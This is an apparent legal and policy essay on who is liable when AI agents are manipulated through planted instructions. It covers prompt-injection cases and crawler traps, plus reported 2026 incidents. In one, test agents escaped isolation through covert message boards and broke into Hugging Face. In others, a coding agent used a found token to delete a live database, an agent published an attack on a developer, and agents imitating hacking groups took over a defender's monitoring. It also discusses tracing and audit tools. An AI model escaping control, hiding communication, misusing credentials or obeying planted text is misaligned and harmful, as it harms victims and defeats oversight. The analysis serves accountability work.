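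Computer-misuse law is harder to apply. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. According to Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A manipulator normally knows what he is doing, but it is unclear whether he has accessed a computer, since he emailed a document to an inbox that accepts mail from anybody and the wholesaler's agent then used its own credentials.

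Another part of the Act covers sending information or commands that intentionally damage a computer. That would fit planted text that makes an agent wipe files, but not a false order for cheese, which doesn't damage the wholesaler's computers. California's hacking law, section 502 of the Penal Code, also covers people who knowingly cause access without permission, which describes a manipulator better. In most cases like the dairy's, a prosecutor would probably find fraud easier to prove than hacking.

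### Traps for other people's agents

Some traps for software are lawful. A honeypot is a decoy computer or account with no legitimate use, so anyone who accesses it is probably an intruder. In March 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, introduced AI Labyrinth, which leads crawlers that ignore a site's no-crawling instructions into a maze of AI-generated pages. Cloudflare fills the pages with true but irrelevant facts, so the maze wastes the crawler owner's time and computing power without spreading false information.

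Nepenthes, a program released the same year, is harsher. It feeds crawlers endless nonsense, partly in the hope of spoiling any model trained on it. This is harder to defend, since people who had never crawled anything would also use the spoiled model.

The law on physical traps suggests a limit. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the owners of an empty farmhouse in Iowa had rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. It hit a man who had come to steal old bottles and jars, and the state's supreme court upheld his award of $30,000. Owners may not use a device to inflict force on trespassers that they could not lawfully inflict in person, at least where only property is at stake. Such a gun would also fire at anyone else who opened the door, including a firefighter.

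Hidden commands on a web page have the same defect. A site owner who hates crawlers may plant an instruction to delete the visitor's files, but the wholesaler's agent could read it while checking the price of cheddar. An instruction to add an odd word to the visiting agent's output would let the owner tell that a machine wrote it, without doing such damage.

Forged safety notices are worse than most traps. Suppose a rival imitates a food-safety agency and publishes a fake recall for listeria in the dairy's cheese. Only the agents that act on recalls will cancel their orders. If this happens often enough, deployers will teach their agents to discount recalls, and eventually someone will eat cheese that does contain listeria.

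The distinction between ruses and perfidy explains why faking a safety signal deserves more severe treatment than other lies. The fake recall exploits the victim's willingness to protect people, as a false white flag does. By this reasoning, even a site owner with a real grievance against crawlers should not be allowed to set traps that imitate recalls, security alerts or emergency messages.

The distinction between perfidy and ruses does not make deception lawful outside war. Hidden text that describes a certain cheese to shopping agents as the best on the market abuses no safety signal, so in war a lie of that kind would be a lawful ruse. In trade, it is likely to break the rules on deceptive selling. The perfidy rule can therefore help a court decide how bad a trap is, but the court has to use ordinary law to decide whether the trap is lawful.

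### The wholesaler's promise to pay

The dairy received an order and shipped the goods, so its simplest claim is for the price. That claim does not require proof that anyone was careless.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets an electronic agent form a contract even if no individual reviewed what it did. The wholesaler would have a good defence if a stranger had forged the order, but manipulating the agent into placing it is more like conning one of the firm's human buyers into a foolish purchase. A firm is normally bound by such a purchase because the seller dealt with somebody the firm had put in charge of buying.

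The wholesaler would have a stronger case if the dairy had reason to be suspicious. An unfamiliar address in the next town might not be enough, but an order fifty times the usual size for delivery to another country probably would be.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small Canadian case from 2024, supports the same conclusion for false statements. An airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay compensation for negligent misrepresentation, because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Nobody had manipulated the chatbot, so the tribunal did not have to consider what reasonable care against manipulation would involve.

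### Negligence and the stranger's crime

Many victims of a manipulated agent, such as a person it defames or a firm whose computers it attacks, have no contract to sue on and must rely on tort, the law of civil wrongs. To win in negligence, a victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

A duty to guard against other people's crimes is unusual but possible. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders on a training exercise slipped away while their officers slept, took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the officers could owe a duty to the owner of the damaged yacht, because they had control of the boys and an escape by boat was the obvious risk. The deployer of an AI agent has much the same kind of control, since the deployer decides what the agent may read,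 which accounts it may use and how much it may spend.

A stranger's deliberate crime often counts as an intervening cause that breaks the chain of causation, but not if it is the very risk the defendant should have guarded against. A locksmith who fits a faulty lock, for example, cannot put all the blame on the burglar. Security researchers have documented indirect prompt injection so thoroughly that a wholesaler whose agent reads strangers' email can hardly claim such an attack was unforeseeable. An attack through a backdoor that no reasonable test would have found is much more likely to break the chain.

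The American Law Institute, whose restatements influence US courts, goes further in its rules on dividing responsibility. Under these rules, a defendant that negligently failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong is liable for the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In a state that follows them, a jury could put 70% of the fault on the manipulator, and the wholesaler would still have to pay all the damages if the manipulator were never found. In other states, the wholesaler would pay only its own share.

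The dairy faces another obstacle, because courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence claims. They make exceptions, including for careless statements that someone reasonably relied on, and the wholesaler's assurance that payment was on its way might qualify. A hospital patient injured because a manipulated agent cancelled an oxygen delivery would not face this obstacle.

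Whether a deployer was careless will often depend on the powers it gave the agent. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a credential problem in a staging environment, where developers test changes. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Brinsa argues that responsibility should rest with the people who designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. No outsider was involved, but a manipulator could have exploited the same token, and a court would then ask why the agent had access to it.

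### Vicarious liability by analogy

Under vicarious liability, employers are liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This requires a wrongdoer whose wrong the law can pass on to the employer, but an AI agent is not a legal person and cannot commit a tort. To apply the doctrine to an agent, a court would have to pretend that it was an employee and ask whether that employee had behaved wrongfully.

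Manipulation makes this pretence awkward. A clerk who acts on a convincing forgery has done nothing wrong, so her employer is not vicariously liable. If any sensible clerk would have spotted the forgery, she was careless and her employer is liable.

A human clerk would not see an instruction hidden in white text on a white page, but an AI agent can read it and obey. A court could treat the agent as careless for obeying text that no human would have obeyed, or it could ask what a reasonable AI agent would have done. The first approach would make deployers liable for nearly every injection. The second would clear them whenever the whole industry's agents were equally vulnerable, which seems worse, because no deployer would then gain by buying a safer agent.

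### The developer, its contracts and the host

A developer may also have been negligent, for instance if it knew that planted text could make its model place orders and told customers the model was safe. The dairy would have to show that the developer owed it a duty even though the two had never dealt with each other. The wholesaler has a contract with the developer, but the developer probably wrote it, and software contracts commonly cap what the supplier must pay, disclaim any promise that the product is secure, and make the customer cover claims by outsiders.

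These terms can leave the wholesaler paying for a weakness it could neither see nor fix. Large customers may be able to negotiate the terms, but small ones usually accept them as written. The terms do not bind the dairy, which never agreed to them, so they affect who finally bears the loss more than whether the dairy can sue.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) limits this shifting of risk for some kinds of harm. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. An injured person can hold the manufacturer liable for damage caused by a defective product without proving fault, and no contract term can take this right away.

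Under Article 13, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer may still try to recover what it paid from that person under national law.

Suppose planted text made an agent switch off the refrigeration in a grocer's cold store, and a customer got food poisoning. If the agent was less safe than people were entitled to expect, its developer would owe the customer full compensation, even though a stranger had planted the text. The customer would have to prove the defect, and a successful attack would not automatically do so. The developer could argue in its defence that the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but this would hardly work for a well-known form of injection.

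The dairy cannot claim under the Directive, because only natural persons can claim and the Directive does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The Directive also applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, not to mere users, so the wholesaler is not liable under it unless it substantially modified the agent. The European Commission proposed separate rules on fault and AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025, which leaves claims against deployers to each country's own law.

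The host of the planted content is usually the hardest party to sue. If the false delivery terms were on a document-sharing site, section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act would generally stop the dairy from treating the site as the publisher of someone else's document. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is protected until it knows of the illegal content, and then it has to act quickly. A site that ignored three warnings about the document could be liable in Europe. Not every host can reasonably be expected to find text that instructs a machine but means nothing to a human reader.

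### Who pays for the cheese

How the loss is divided depends on the details. Suppose the cheese was worth €40,000. The wholesaler had switched off human approval to save time and allowed its agent to order on credit for delivery to any address. The developer had mentioned the risk of injection deep in its documentation. The host removed the document as soon as it heard about it. The dairy noticed the new address but did not phone the wholesaler, because they had done business for years. The manipulator owes the whole sum under every rule, though nobody can find him.

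| Rule | Wholesaler | Developer | Host | Dairy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract for the price | €40,000 | Nothing to the dairy | Nothing | Bears no loss |
| Negligence, with the manipulator's share passed on | €32,000 | €4,000 | Nothing | Bears €4,000 |
| Vicarious liability by analogy | €40,000 if a sensible clerk would have refused | Nothing | Nothing | Bears the loss otherwise |
| EU product liability | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Bears the loss |
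| Strict liability for deployers | €40,000 | Nothing to the dairy | Nothing | Bears no loss |

The negligence figures are only one reasonable division, and they assume that a court allows the claim even though the loss is financial. The wholesaler bears most of the loss because it removed the one check that would probably have stopped the order. The developer bears a small share because its warning was accurate but easy to miss. The dairy bears the same share because a phone call would have exposed the fraud, although a court might well excuse it for trusting an old customer. If the wholesaler had kept the approval step and a diligent manager had still missed the trick, the wholesaler's share would fall to little or nothing, and most of the loss would stay with the dairy.

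The dairy should sue on the contract, because the deployer is already close to strictly liable for broken promises. The dispute about fault mainly concerns victims who were never promised anything.

### The 2026 disputes over stray agents

The prominent disputes of 2026 concern agents that strayed without any outsider prompting them. The largest began with a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, described in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026). The test used agents running on two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, with guardrails that OpenAI had reduced for the test. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet, concluded that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, would have the answers, and broke in. Independent investigators found that about 700 agents took part.

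Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises LASST's account of the events, and the timeline would matter in any negligence case. According to that account, agents had turned an internal software tool into a covert message board and used it to reach the internet by 26 May. OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, after which the agents quickly built a new message board. On 10 and 11 July, they used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face.

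LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 of California's Penal Code by knowingly causing the access. It wants court orders and legal fees but no damages. Hugging Face, the obvious victim, has not sued, so LASST has to show an injury of its own. It points to the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a separate suit on 16 November, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. The suit claims that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly, and it seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits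 from the alleged practices, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Neither case had produced a reported ruling by mid-November.

In June, another OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published by Information Age in November 2026, reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". If someone had manipulated an agent into a breach like this, a three-month delay would have given them time to remove the text they had planted and made OpenAI look guiltier.

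Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), rejects the idea that agents are independent actors. He argued on 25 September that existing law already applies, that an agent is a tool, and that nobody asks what to do about a tool when it does what someone told it to do (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*). He also stressed audit trails. The FTC has opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The White House also prefers lawsuits to new rules, although experts doubt that US law covers rogue agents (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

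Anthropic has told prospective investors that it doesn't know how large its own exposure is. Its prospectus warns that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* reports that the company is also unsure how far its contracts would protect it. A wholesaler trying to recover what it had paid the dairy would be the kind of customer to test those contracts.

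### From stray agents to manipulated ones

The hardest legal question in the Hugging Face cases is whose intention counts. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. But no human at OpenAI told the agents to hack anyone. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not rely on the federal hacking statute as it stands.

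Ohm's substitution gives a different result for a manipulated agent. The report would then describe an employee fooled by a con man, which would embarrass the employer but would not be an admission of a crime. The manipulator is also a human with the necessary intent. Criminal law therefore leaves a smaller gap for manipulated agents than for those that stray on their own, if the police can identify the manipulator.

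California's AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the alleged harm autonomously. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. LASST relies on this provision to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents.

But AB 316 still allows other defences. A defendant can present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The wholesaler could not defend itself by claiming that its agent had decided by itself to order the cheese, but it could show that a stranger's document had made the agent do so. A framed deployer therefore has a real argument if it can prove manipulation, but if it only suspects manipulation, all it can argue is that the agent acted by itself, which AB 316 rules out as a defence.

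The disputes also bear on what deployers should have foreseen. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly plead ignorance. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California takes a similar line, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Each publicised injection makes it harder for the next deployer to claim surprise. How specific the foresight must be is as unsettled here as it is for states.

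Ferguson's position is less clear when an agent has been manipulated. If the agent is a tool and the manipulator told it what to do, the manipulator used the tool. Two years before his remarks on agents, Ferguson dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer because third parties could misuse a general-purpose product, and the FTC later cancelled the order. A developer framed by a manipulator would cite that dissent. The FTC could answer that Rytr's users chose to write fake reviews, whereas the wholesaler never chose to cheat a dairy and relied on the developer to stop strangers from manipulating the agent.

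### Strict liability, fault and the manipulator's incentives

The deployer pays whenever its agent does harm under strict liability, but only if it was careless under fault-based liability. Economists usually compare the two rules by the precautions they encourage. With invented figures for the wholesaler, both rules appear to encourage much the same precautions.

Suppose that human approval of new delivery addresses costs a wholesaler €2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a €40,000 fraud from 10% to 1%. The expected yearly loss falls from €4,000 to €400. This saving of €3,600 exceeds the cost of approval, so a court should regard a wholesaler without it as careless. A strictly liable wholesaler would choose approval to save money, and one liable only for fault would choose it to avoid being at fault. However, the wholesaler bears the remaining expected loss of €400 a year under strict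 liability, while the dairy bears it under fault liability.

This calculation treats the chance of fraud as fixed, but a rival who wants the wholesaler to pay can raise it. Under strict liability, one successful trick costs even a careful wholesaler €40,000, and the rival can count on that in advance. The more reliably the law compensates victims, the more useful it is to a rival trying to harm the wholesaler. A dishonest victim could also exploit the rule by arranging its own injury or by agreeing with the manipulator to split the compensation.

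Fault-based liability stops the manipulator from making careful deployers pay compensation. He would then look for careless ones, or use a well-known trick so that the wholesaler seemed negligent for falling for it. He might also plant evidence of negligence, such as a fake warning email dated the month before. The dairy would also have to prove carelessness from records that the wholesaler holds, which is hard for a small business.

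The choice between the two rules also affects whether anyone looks for the manipulator. If a wholesaler can escape liability by proving that its agent was manipulated and that it took care, it has a good reason to keep records, though a guilty wholesaler's incentive to invent a manipulator is just as strong. A strictly liable wholesaler would still be liable to the dairy after exposing the manipulator, so it would investigate only to recover its money from him or to repair its reputation.

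A mixed rule seems better than either. Deployers should be bound by the orders and promises their agents make, as contract law already tends to require, because they can limit their exposure in advance. For example, a wholesaler that gives its agent a credit limit of €5,000 also limits how much it can lose if a rival manipulates the agent into placing an order. For other harm, the deployer could be liable unless it proves that it took reasonable care, so the victim would not have to reconstruct what happened inside someone else's systems. A manipulator could still injure people through a careful deployer's agent, but could no longer be sure that the deployer would have to pay for the harm.

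This leaves some innocent victims unpaid when the deployer was careful and the manipulator has disappeared. Compulsory insurance or an industry fund could cover them, as similar schemes in many countries do for people injured by untraced drivers. A rival of the deployer would gain little from causing such a payment, because it would come from a fund to which the rival probably contributed. The fund would have to check claims strictly, since it would also attract claims from businesses that had lost goods in ordinary ways.

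## Telling a framed principal from a guilty one

The wholesaler whose agent ordered the cheese will say that a stranger tricked the agent. A wholesaler that wanted free cheese and wrote the planted document itself would say the same. The dairy has the same emails and the same unpaid invoice in both cases. An innocent wholesaler may be unable to prove manipulation, because the planted text may be gone by the time anyone looks. It is also very easy for a guilty wholesaler to invent a manipulator.

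Investigators have to work out whose agent acted, what caused the harm, whether anyone broke a rule, and who wanted the harm to happen. Evidence about one of these is easy to mistake for evidence about another.

### The Matplotlib affair

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly attacked a software developer, and outsiders could not establish whether a human had told it to. The developer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain Matplotlib, a charting library for Python. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to the library. The proposal was clearly AI-generated, and Shambaugh closed it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that it had written attacking him. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, dates the incident to 11 February and lists the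 deployer as unknown.

In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh described collecting the agent's public GitHub activity with a reader's help. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and it published the attack eight hours into that stretch. He took this as good evidence that the agent was running by itself at the time. But the pattern does not show what instructions the agent had when it started. Shambaugh pointed out that someone could have begun the session by telling it to hit back at anyone who tried to stop it.

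He asked the owner to come forward and prove ownership by sending him a unique key, then posting the same key from one of the agent's accounts. That would prove who controlled the account now, but not who had controlled it on the night of the attack or what that person had ordered.

Someone came forward anonymously as the agent's operator. According to The Shamblog, the operator described the agent as a social experiment to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have sent the agent only short messages. In one of these, sent after complaints arrived, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

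The operator also released the file that set the agent's personality. The file called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right, but also not to be "an asshole". The file invited the agent to make edits, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared.

Shambaugh weighed three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Some of the evidence for it | Odds |
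|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote the attack by itself | Long posts with invented facts appeared too quickly for a human to have written them by hand, and the agent later apologised and attacked nobody else | 75% |
| The operator ordered or approved it | The operator was anonymous, could have sent messages throughout the 59 hours and waited six days to come forward | 20% |
| A human was posing as an agent | Nobody had seen such an attack before, and one study estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook | 5% |

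He even compared punctuation. The operator's statement had spelling mistakes and curly apostrophes, whereas the agent's posts had straight apostrophes. This suggests that different writers produced them, though a careful liar could have faked these differences too.

The odds are the victim's own judgement. They add up to 100% without including the possibility that an outsider had influenced the agent. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the agent had spent time on Moltbook, where it could read posts by strangers' agents, and it could rewrite its own personality file. If a stranger had persuaded it to add a line about never backing down, the public evidence might have looked much the same.

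Only the operator had the evidence that could have shown whether they ordered the agent's harmful act. Outsiders had no logs of the agent's activity beyond GitHub, and no AI company had a complete record because the operator had switched between models from several companies. The operator later deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). They could have done this out of embarrassment or to destroy proof of an order.

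### Tracing an agent to its owner

Shambaugh never learned the operator's name. *Who Owns This Agent?* proposes a way to find the account behind an agent that runs on a model hosted by an AI company. The victim sees what the agent does but not whose account it uses. The company can link every session to an account through its logs, but does not know which session caused the harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, the two companies investigated separately, and the source became clear only when they connected their findings.

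The researchers bridge this gap with a "canary", a distinctive signal that travels through the agent into the company's logs:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary where the agent will read it and notes the time.
2. The agent passes what it reads to its model, so the canary enters the logs.
3. The authorised body asks each AI company to search for the canary within a narrow period.
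4. Each company draws up a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts.

An invented reference number is enough if the owner is not hiding. An owner who is hiding could have software reword everything before it reaches the model, which would destroy the number. For these owners, the researchers combine broader features, such as a caller's mood and the subject of the call. The authorised body secretly picks a few features from a long list, and the company looks for sessions that contain most of them.

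The researchers tested this on synthetic conversations, web pages and an agent that solved hacking puzzles. The table gives results with five secret features. The company had to detect three of them in conversations and four in the other settings. In targeted rewriting, the owner knows the whole list and tries to replace every feature on it.

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked material wrongly matched |
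|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking puzzles | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An owner can try to evade detection by rewriting messages, but with nine features in each conversation, targeted rewriting reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%. It also doubled the length of the messages and removed 28% of the names in them. The owner could instead discard every conversation that might contain a canary, but under one of the stricter settings this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations.

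Wrong matches are a bigger concern for innocent owners. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the search period, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong matches alongside the right one. A stricter setting, with nine features and a threshold of six, cut the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 wrong matches in the same example, but the search missed about a fifth of the marked conversations. The researchers therefore treat the list as a starting point for an investigation and want it reviewed by the company's abuse team or through a legal process before anyone acts.

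Even a correct match identifies only the account. The researchers note that in an indirect prompt injection, the account is still responsible for the session but the outside attacker is the "proximate cause". They consider this a matter for whoever responds after the trace.

Tracing is likely to find framed principals more reliably than guilty ones who are hiding. It does not work on agents whose owners run the model on their own hardware, as a determined criminal could. An ordinary wholesaler would probably use a hosted model and have no reason to filter its email for canaries, so a simple reference number would be enough to trace its agent. Tracing can also make the frame more convincing. The dairy started with an email address, and after the trace it would have an AI company's confirmation that the order came from the wholesaler's account.

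The same logs could help the wholesaler, because they contain the text the model received, including any planted instructions. But companies may keep logs for only a limited time, so the wholesaler would have to ask quickly. The text also would not reveal who wrote it, because an AI company does not see how text reached its model. A wholesaler that had inserted the instructions itself could leave the same log entry as one that had received them from a stranger.

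### Imitating a hacking group

Investigators may also try to identify the manipulator by its methods. If Beta broke into Alpha's network to poison the training data for the underwater fleet, Alpha's analysts would compare the intruder's techniques with those of known hacking groups. Governments rely partly on such comparisons when they accuse each other of cyberattacks. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists the techniques that analysts associate with each group.

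*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could copy these techniques. The researchers told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to act as one of five groups linked to Russia, China or North Korea, using the catalogue's descriptions. The agents attacked simulated networks after an AI defender had 30 minutes to secure them. In 20 experiments of about six hours each, the attackers succeeded in all ten on a company network but in none of the ten on a military network whose parts were better separated.

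On the company network, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used appear in the official profile of the group they were imitating, depending on the group. The agents matched APT29, a group linked to Russian foreign intelligence, most closely (33 of 41 techniques) and North Korea's Lazarus Group least closely (21 of 38). Balassone and colleagues conclude that anyone with a suitable model could now stage an attack that looks like the work of a foreign state.

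Their other findings partly undercut this. The agents began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, whichever group they were imitating. In eight of the ten successful attacks they took over the defender's own monitoring software, a tactic that none of the profiles describes. They did not use the custom malware or encrypted control channels that help analysts recognise the real groups. Analysts who saw such an attack might well fail to identify anyone, which would help the attacker avoid blame but would not frame another state.

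The match rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline, because an agent with no assigned group might match the same profiles fairly well just by using common techniques. The experiments measured overlap with a catalogue, not whether the attacks would fool experienced analysts. They do show that a list of techniques is weak evidence of who was responsible.

Copying a group's style is impersonation rather than framing through an agent, but it could mislead a framed principal looking for its manipulator. If Beta imitated the hackers of a fourth state, Delta, while it poisoned the fleet's data, Alpha might defend itself by wrongly accusing Delta. If Delta had in fact poisoned the data, it could reply that anyone can now imitate its hackers.

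### How Audita calculates responsibility

Neither an owner's name nor a hacking style explains how the harm came about. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system meant to explain this in workplaces where AI agents, robots and human supervisors give each other instructions. The system keeps a record that nobody can secretly alter and calculates responsibility from it.

Every participant signs its messages with a private cryptographic key. Each message records its author, its content, its intended effect and the earlier messages it acts on. Du and Chen treat an agent's citation of a command as an admission that it acted on that command. At regular intervals, a recorder computes a digital fingerprint of the new messages, links it to the previous fingerprint and publishes it. If anyone later changes or deletes a message, the record no longer matches the published fingerprint. In one version,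 the operator, its suppliers and its insurer all sign each fingerprint, so none of them can rewrite the record alone.

After an accident, investigators define the outcome they want to explain, such as a robot coming within half a metre of a worker. The calculation then has four steps:

1. A "production gate" removes every message whose effect never reached the outcome. If a supervisor stopped a dangerous command before the robot obeyed it, for example, that command drops out.
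2. The program searches for the smallest sets of remaining messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome. A required message that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, can also belong to such a set.
3. It gives each set a degree of responsibility, based on the set's size.
4. It re-runs the incident with those changes, and reports the cause only if the outcome disappears or becomes sufficiently less likely.

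The degree of responsibility is

ρ = 1 / (|X*| + |W*|)

where X* is the set of messages that have to change to prevent the outcome, and W* is the set of messages that have to stay as they were for the test to work. The bars mean the number of messages in each set. A participant's degree is the highest that any of its messages receives. In all of Du and Chen's scenarios W* is empty, so the degree is simply one divided by the number of messages that have to change.

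Suppose two planning agents, A and B, each order a robot arm to speed up beside a worker, and either order alone would cause an accident. Only removing both orders prevents it, so X* contains two messages, W* contains none, and each agent's degree of responsibility is 1 / (2 + 0) = ½. Under a simpler method that removes one message at a time, neither agent would count as a cause.

Now suppose a lock on the arm had stopped B's order from taking effect. The production gate excludes B's order, and removing A's order alone prevents the accident. A's degree is therefore 1 / (1 + 0) = 1 and B's is 0, even though B sent the same order as before.

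These degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares. If an accident required both that a robot move and that a supervisor fail to stop it, each would have a degree of 1, because a change by either would have prevented the harm.

A positive degree shows only that the participant was involved, meaning that it was a cause. The participant is culpable only if it also broke a duty that the operator registered beforehand, and if its own signed messages, or its failure to send a required one, show the breach. The robot that moved as instructed is therefore only involved, while the supervisor that should have stopped it is culpable.

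### Framing by an insider

A participant with a valid key can frame another without forging anything. Suppose the wholesaler and a haulier share an Audita record. The haulier programs its agent to switch off a lorry's refrigeration whenever the wholesaler's agent confirms a delivery, and to cite the confirmation as its reason. When the wholesaler's agent sends an ordinary confirmation, the dairy's cheese spoils.

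Without the confirmation, the cheese would have been fine, so the wholesaler's message is a true cause of the loss and its degree of responsibility is 1. Checking signatures would not change this, because all the messages are authentic and the re-run correctly shows that the outcome depended on the confirmation.

But the wholesaler's agent broke no duty by confirming a delivery, so Audita reports that it was involved but not culpable. Du and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, other participants can never make a rule-abiding participant culpable, even when they make it a cause of harm, because a finding of culpability needs evidence from that participant's own conduct.

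Audita can also name the framer, in what Du and Chen call a blame-shift certificate:

1. Each participant has a reference policy that describes how it ought to behave. Someone registers this before the incident, or the investigators declare it openly afterwards.
2. The program compares what the haulier's agent did with what the policy would have done in the same situation. The difference is that it switched off the refrigeration.
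3. It re-runs the incident with the haulier's agent following the policy.
4. The cheese no longer spoils, so the wholesaler's confirmation is no longer a cause of any loss. The haulier's deviation is what made it one, and the certificate records this.

The same formula applies to the framer. Only one deviation has to change, so the haulier's responsibility for the framing is 1 / (1 + 0) = 1.

Du and Chen's other attack is subtler because the attacker does not cause the accident. A rule-abiding agent sends a vehicle down a corridor while someone else breaks a speed limit. The attacker's policy is to send a second vehicle the same way, which would make a collision inevitable, but it sends a harmless command instead. The collision would have happened either way, but the attacker's deviation makes it depend on the rule-abiding agent's choice of route. The certificate identifies this effect.

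In 600 simulated incidents, these attacks always raised the victim's involvement to 1, but Audita never classified the victim as culpable and always identified the attacker. Du and Chen also tried to make the certificate blame the framing on an innocent third participant, whose harmless deviation had helped make the victim a cause. In 330 attempts, Audita never classified that participant as culpable of framing and always identified the real attacker. Du and Chen designed these attacks from their own theory, so the results confirm that the program behaves as proved, but a hostile outsider might find other attacks.

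### How Audita compares with AI judges

The usual automated method is to give the log to a language model and ask it who was at fault. Du and Chen compared Audita with such judges on teams of language models that solved school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined their answers and one that checked the result. The researchers introduced errors and measured how far each method's ratings of responsibility were from the true values. The average error was 0.159 for Audita and 0.589 for the judge. The best competing method, which divides credit among participants using a formula from game theory, had an error of 0.223. In a further test on three models, it beat Audita on the weakest one.

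The comparison favours Audita in one respect, because Du and Chen's measure of true responsibility takes registered duties into account, and two agents shared responsibility in 95–98% of the failures. A judge that names one culprit could not have matched the measure in those cases. When Du and Chen removed the duties from Audita, its error rose to 0.408, so much of its advantage comes from including them.

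The language-model judges' readiness to accuse someone is more worrying. Du and Chen also simulated workplace accidents with known causes, based mostly on 42 public records of robot accidents. In 300 of these simulations, an outside event caused the harm and no participant was responsible. Audita blamed nobody in these cases, but the language-model judges named a culprit in every run, even though the instructions allowed them to answer "none". If an investigator gave such a judge the log of a framed agent, it would probably accuse someone named in the log, and the log usually doesn't name the manipulator.

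Audita's record also resisted tampering. Forged entries had no effect because they lacked valid signatures. When Du and Chen removed the signatures and seals from the same record, forgeries framed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts. Deletion is harder to resist, but it does not fully clear a participant. In the example with two planning agents, deleting B's order from the record would change A's degree from ½ to a range between ½ and 1, and Audita would report that one of B's messages was missing. If the Matplotlib operator's agent had kept such a record, deleting the server would have left a visible gap.

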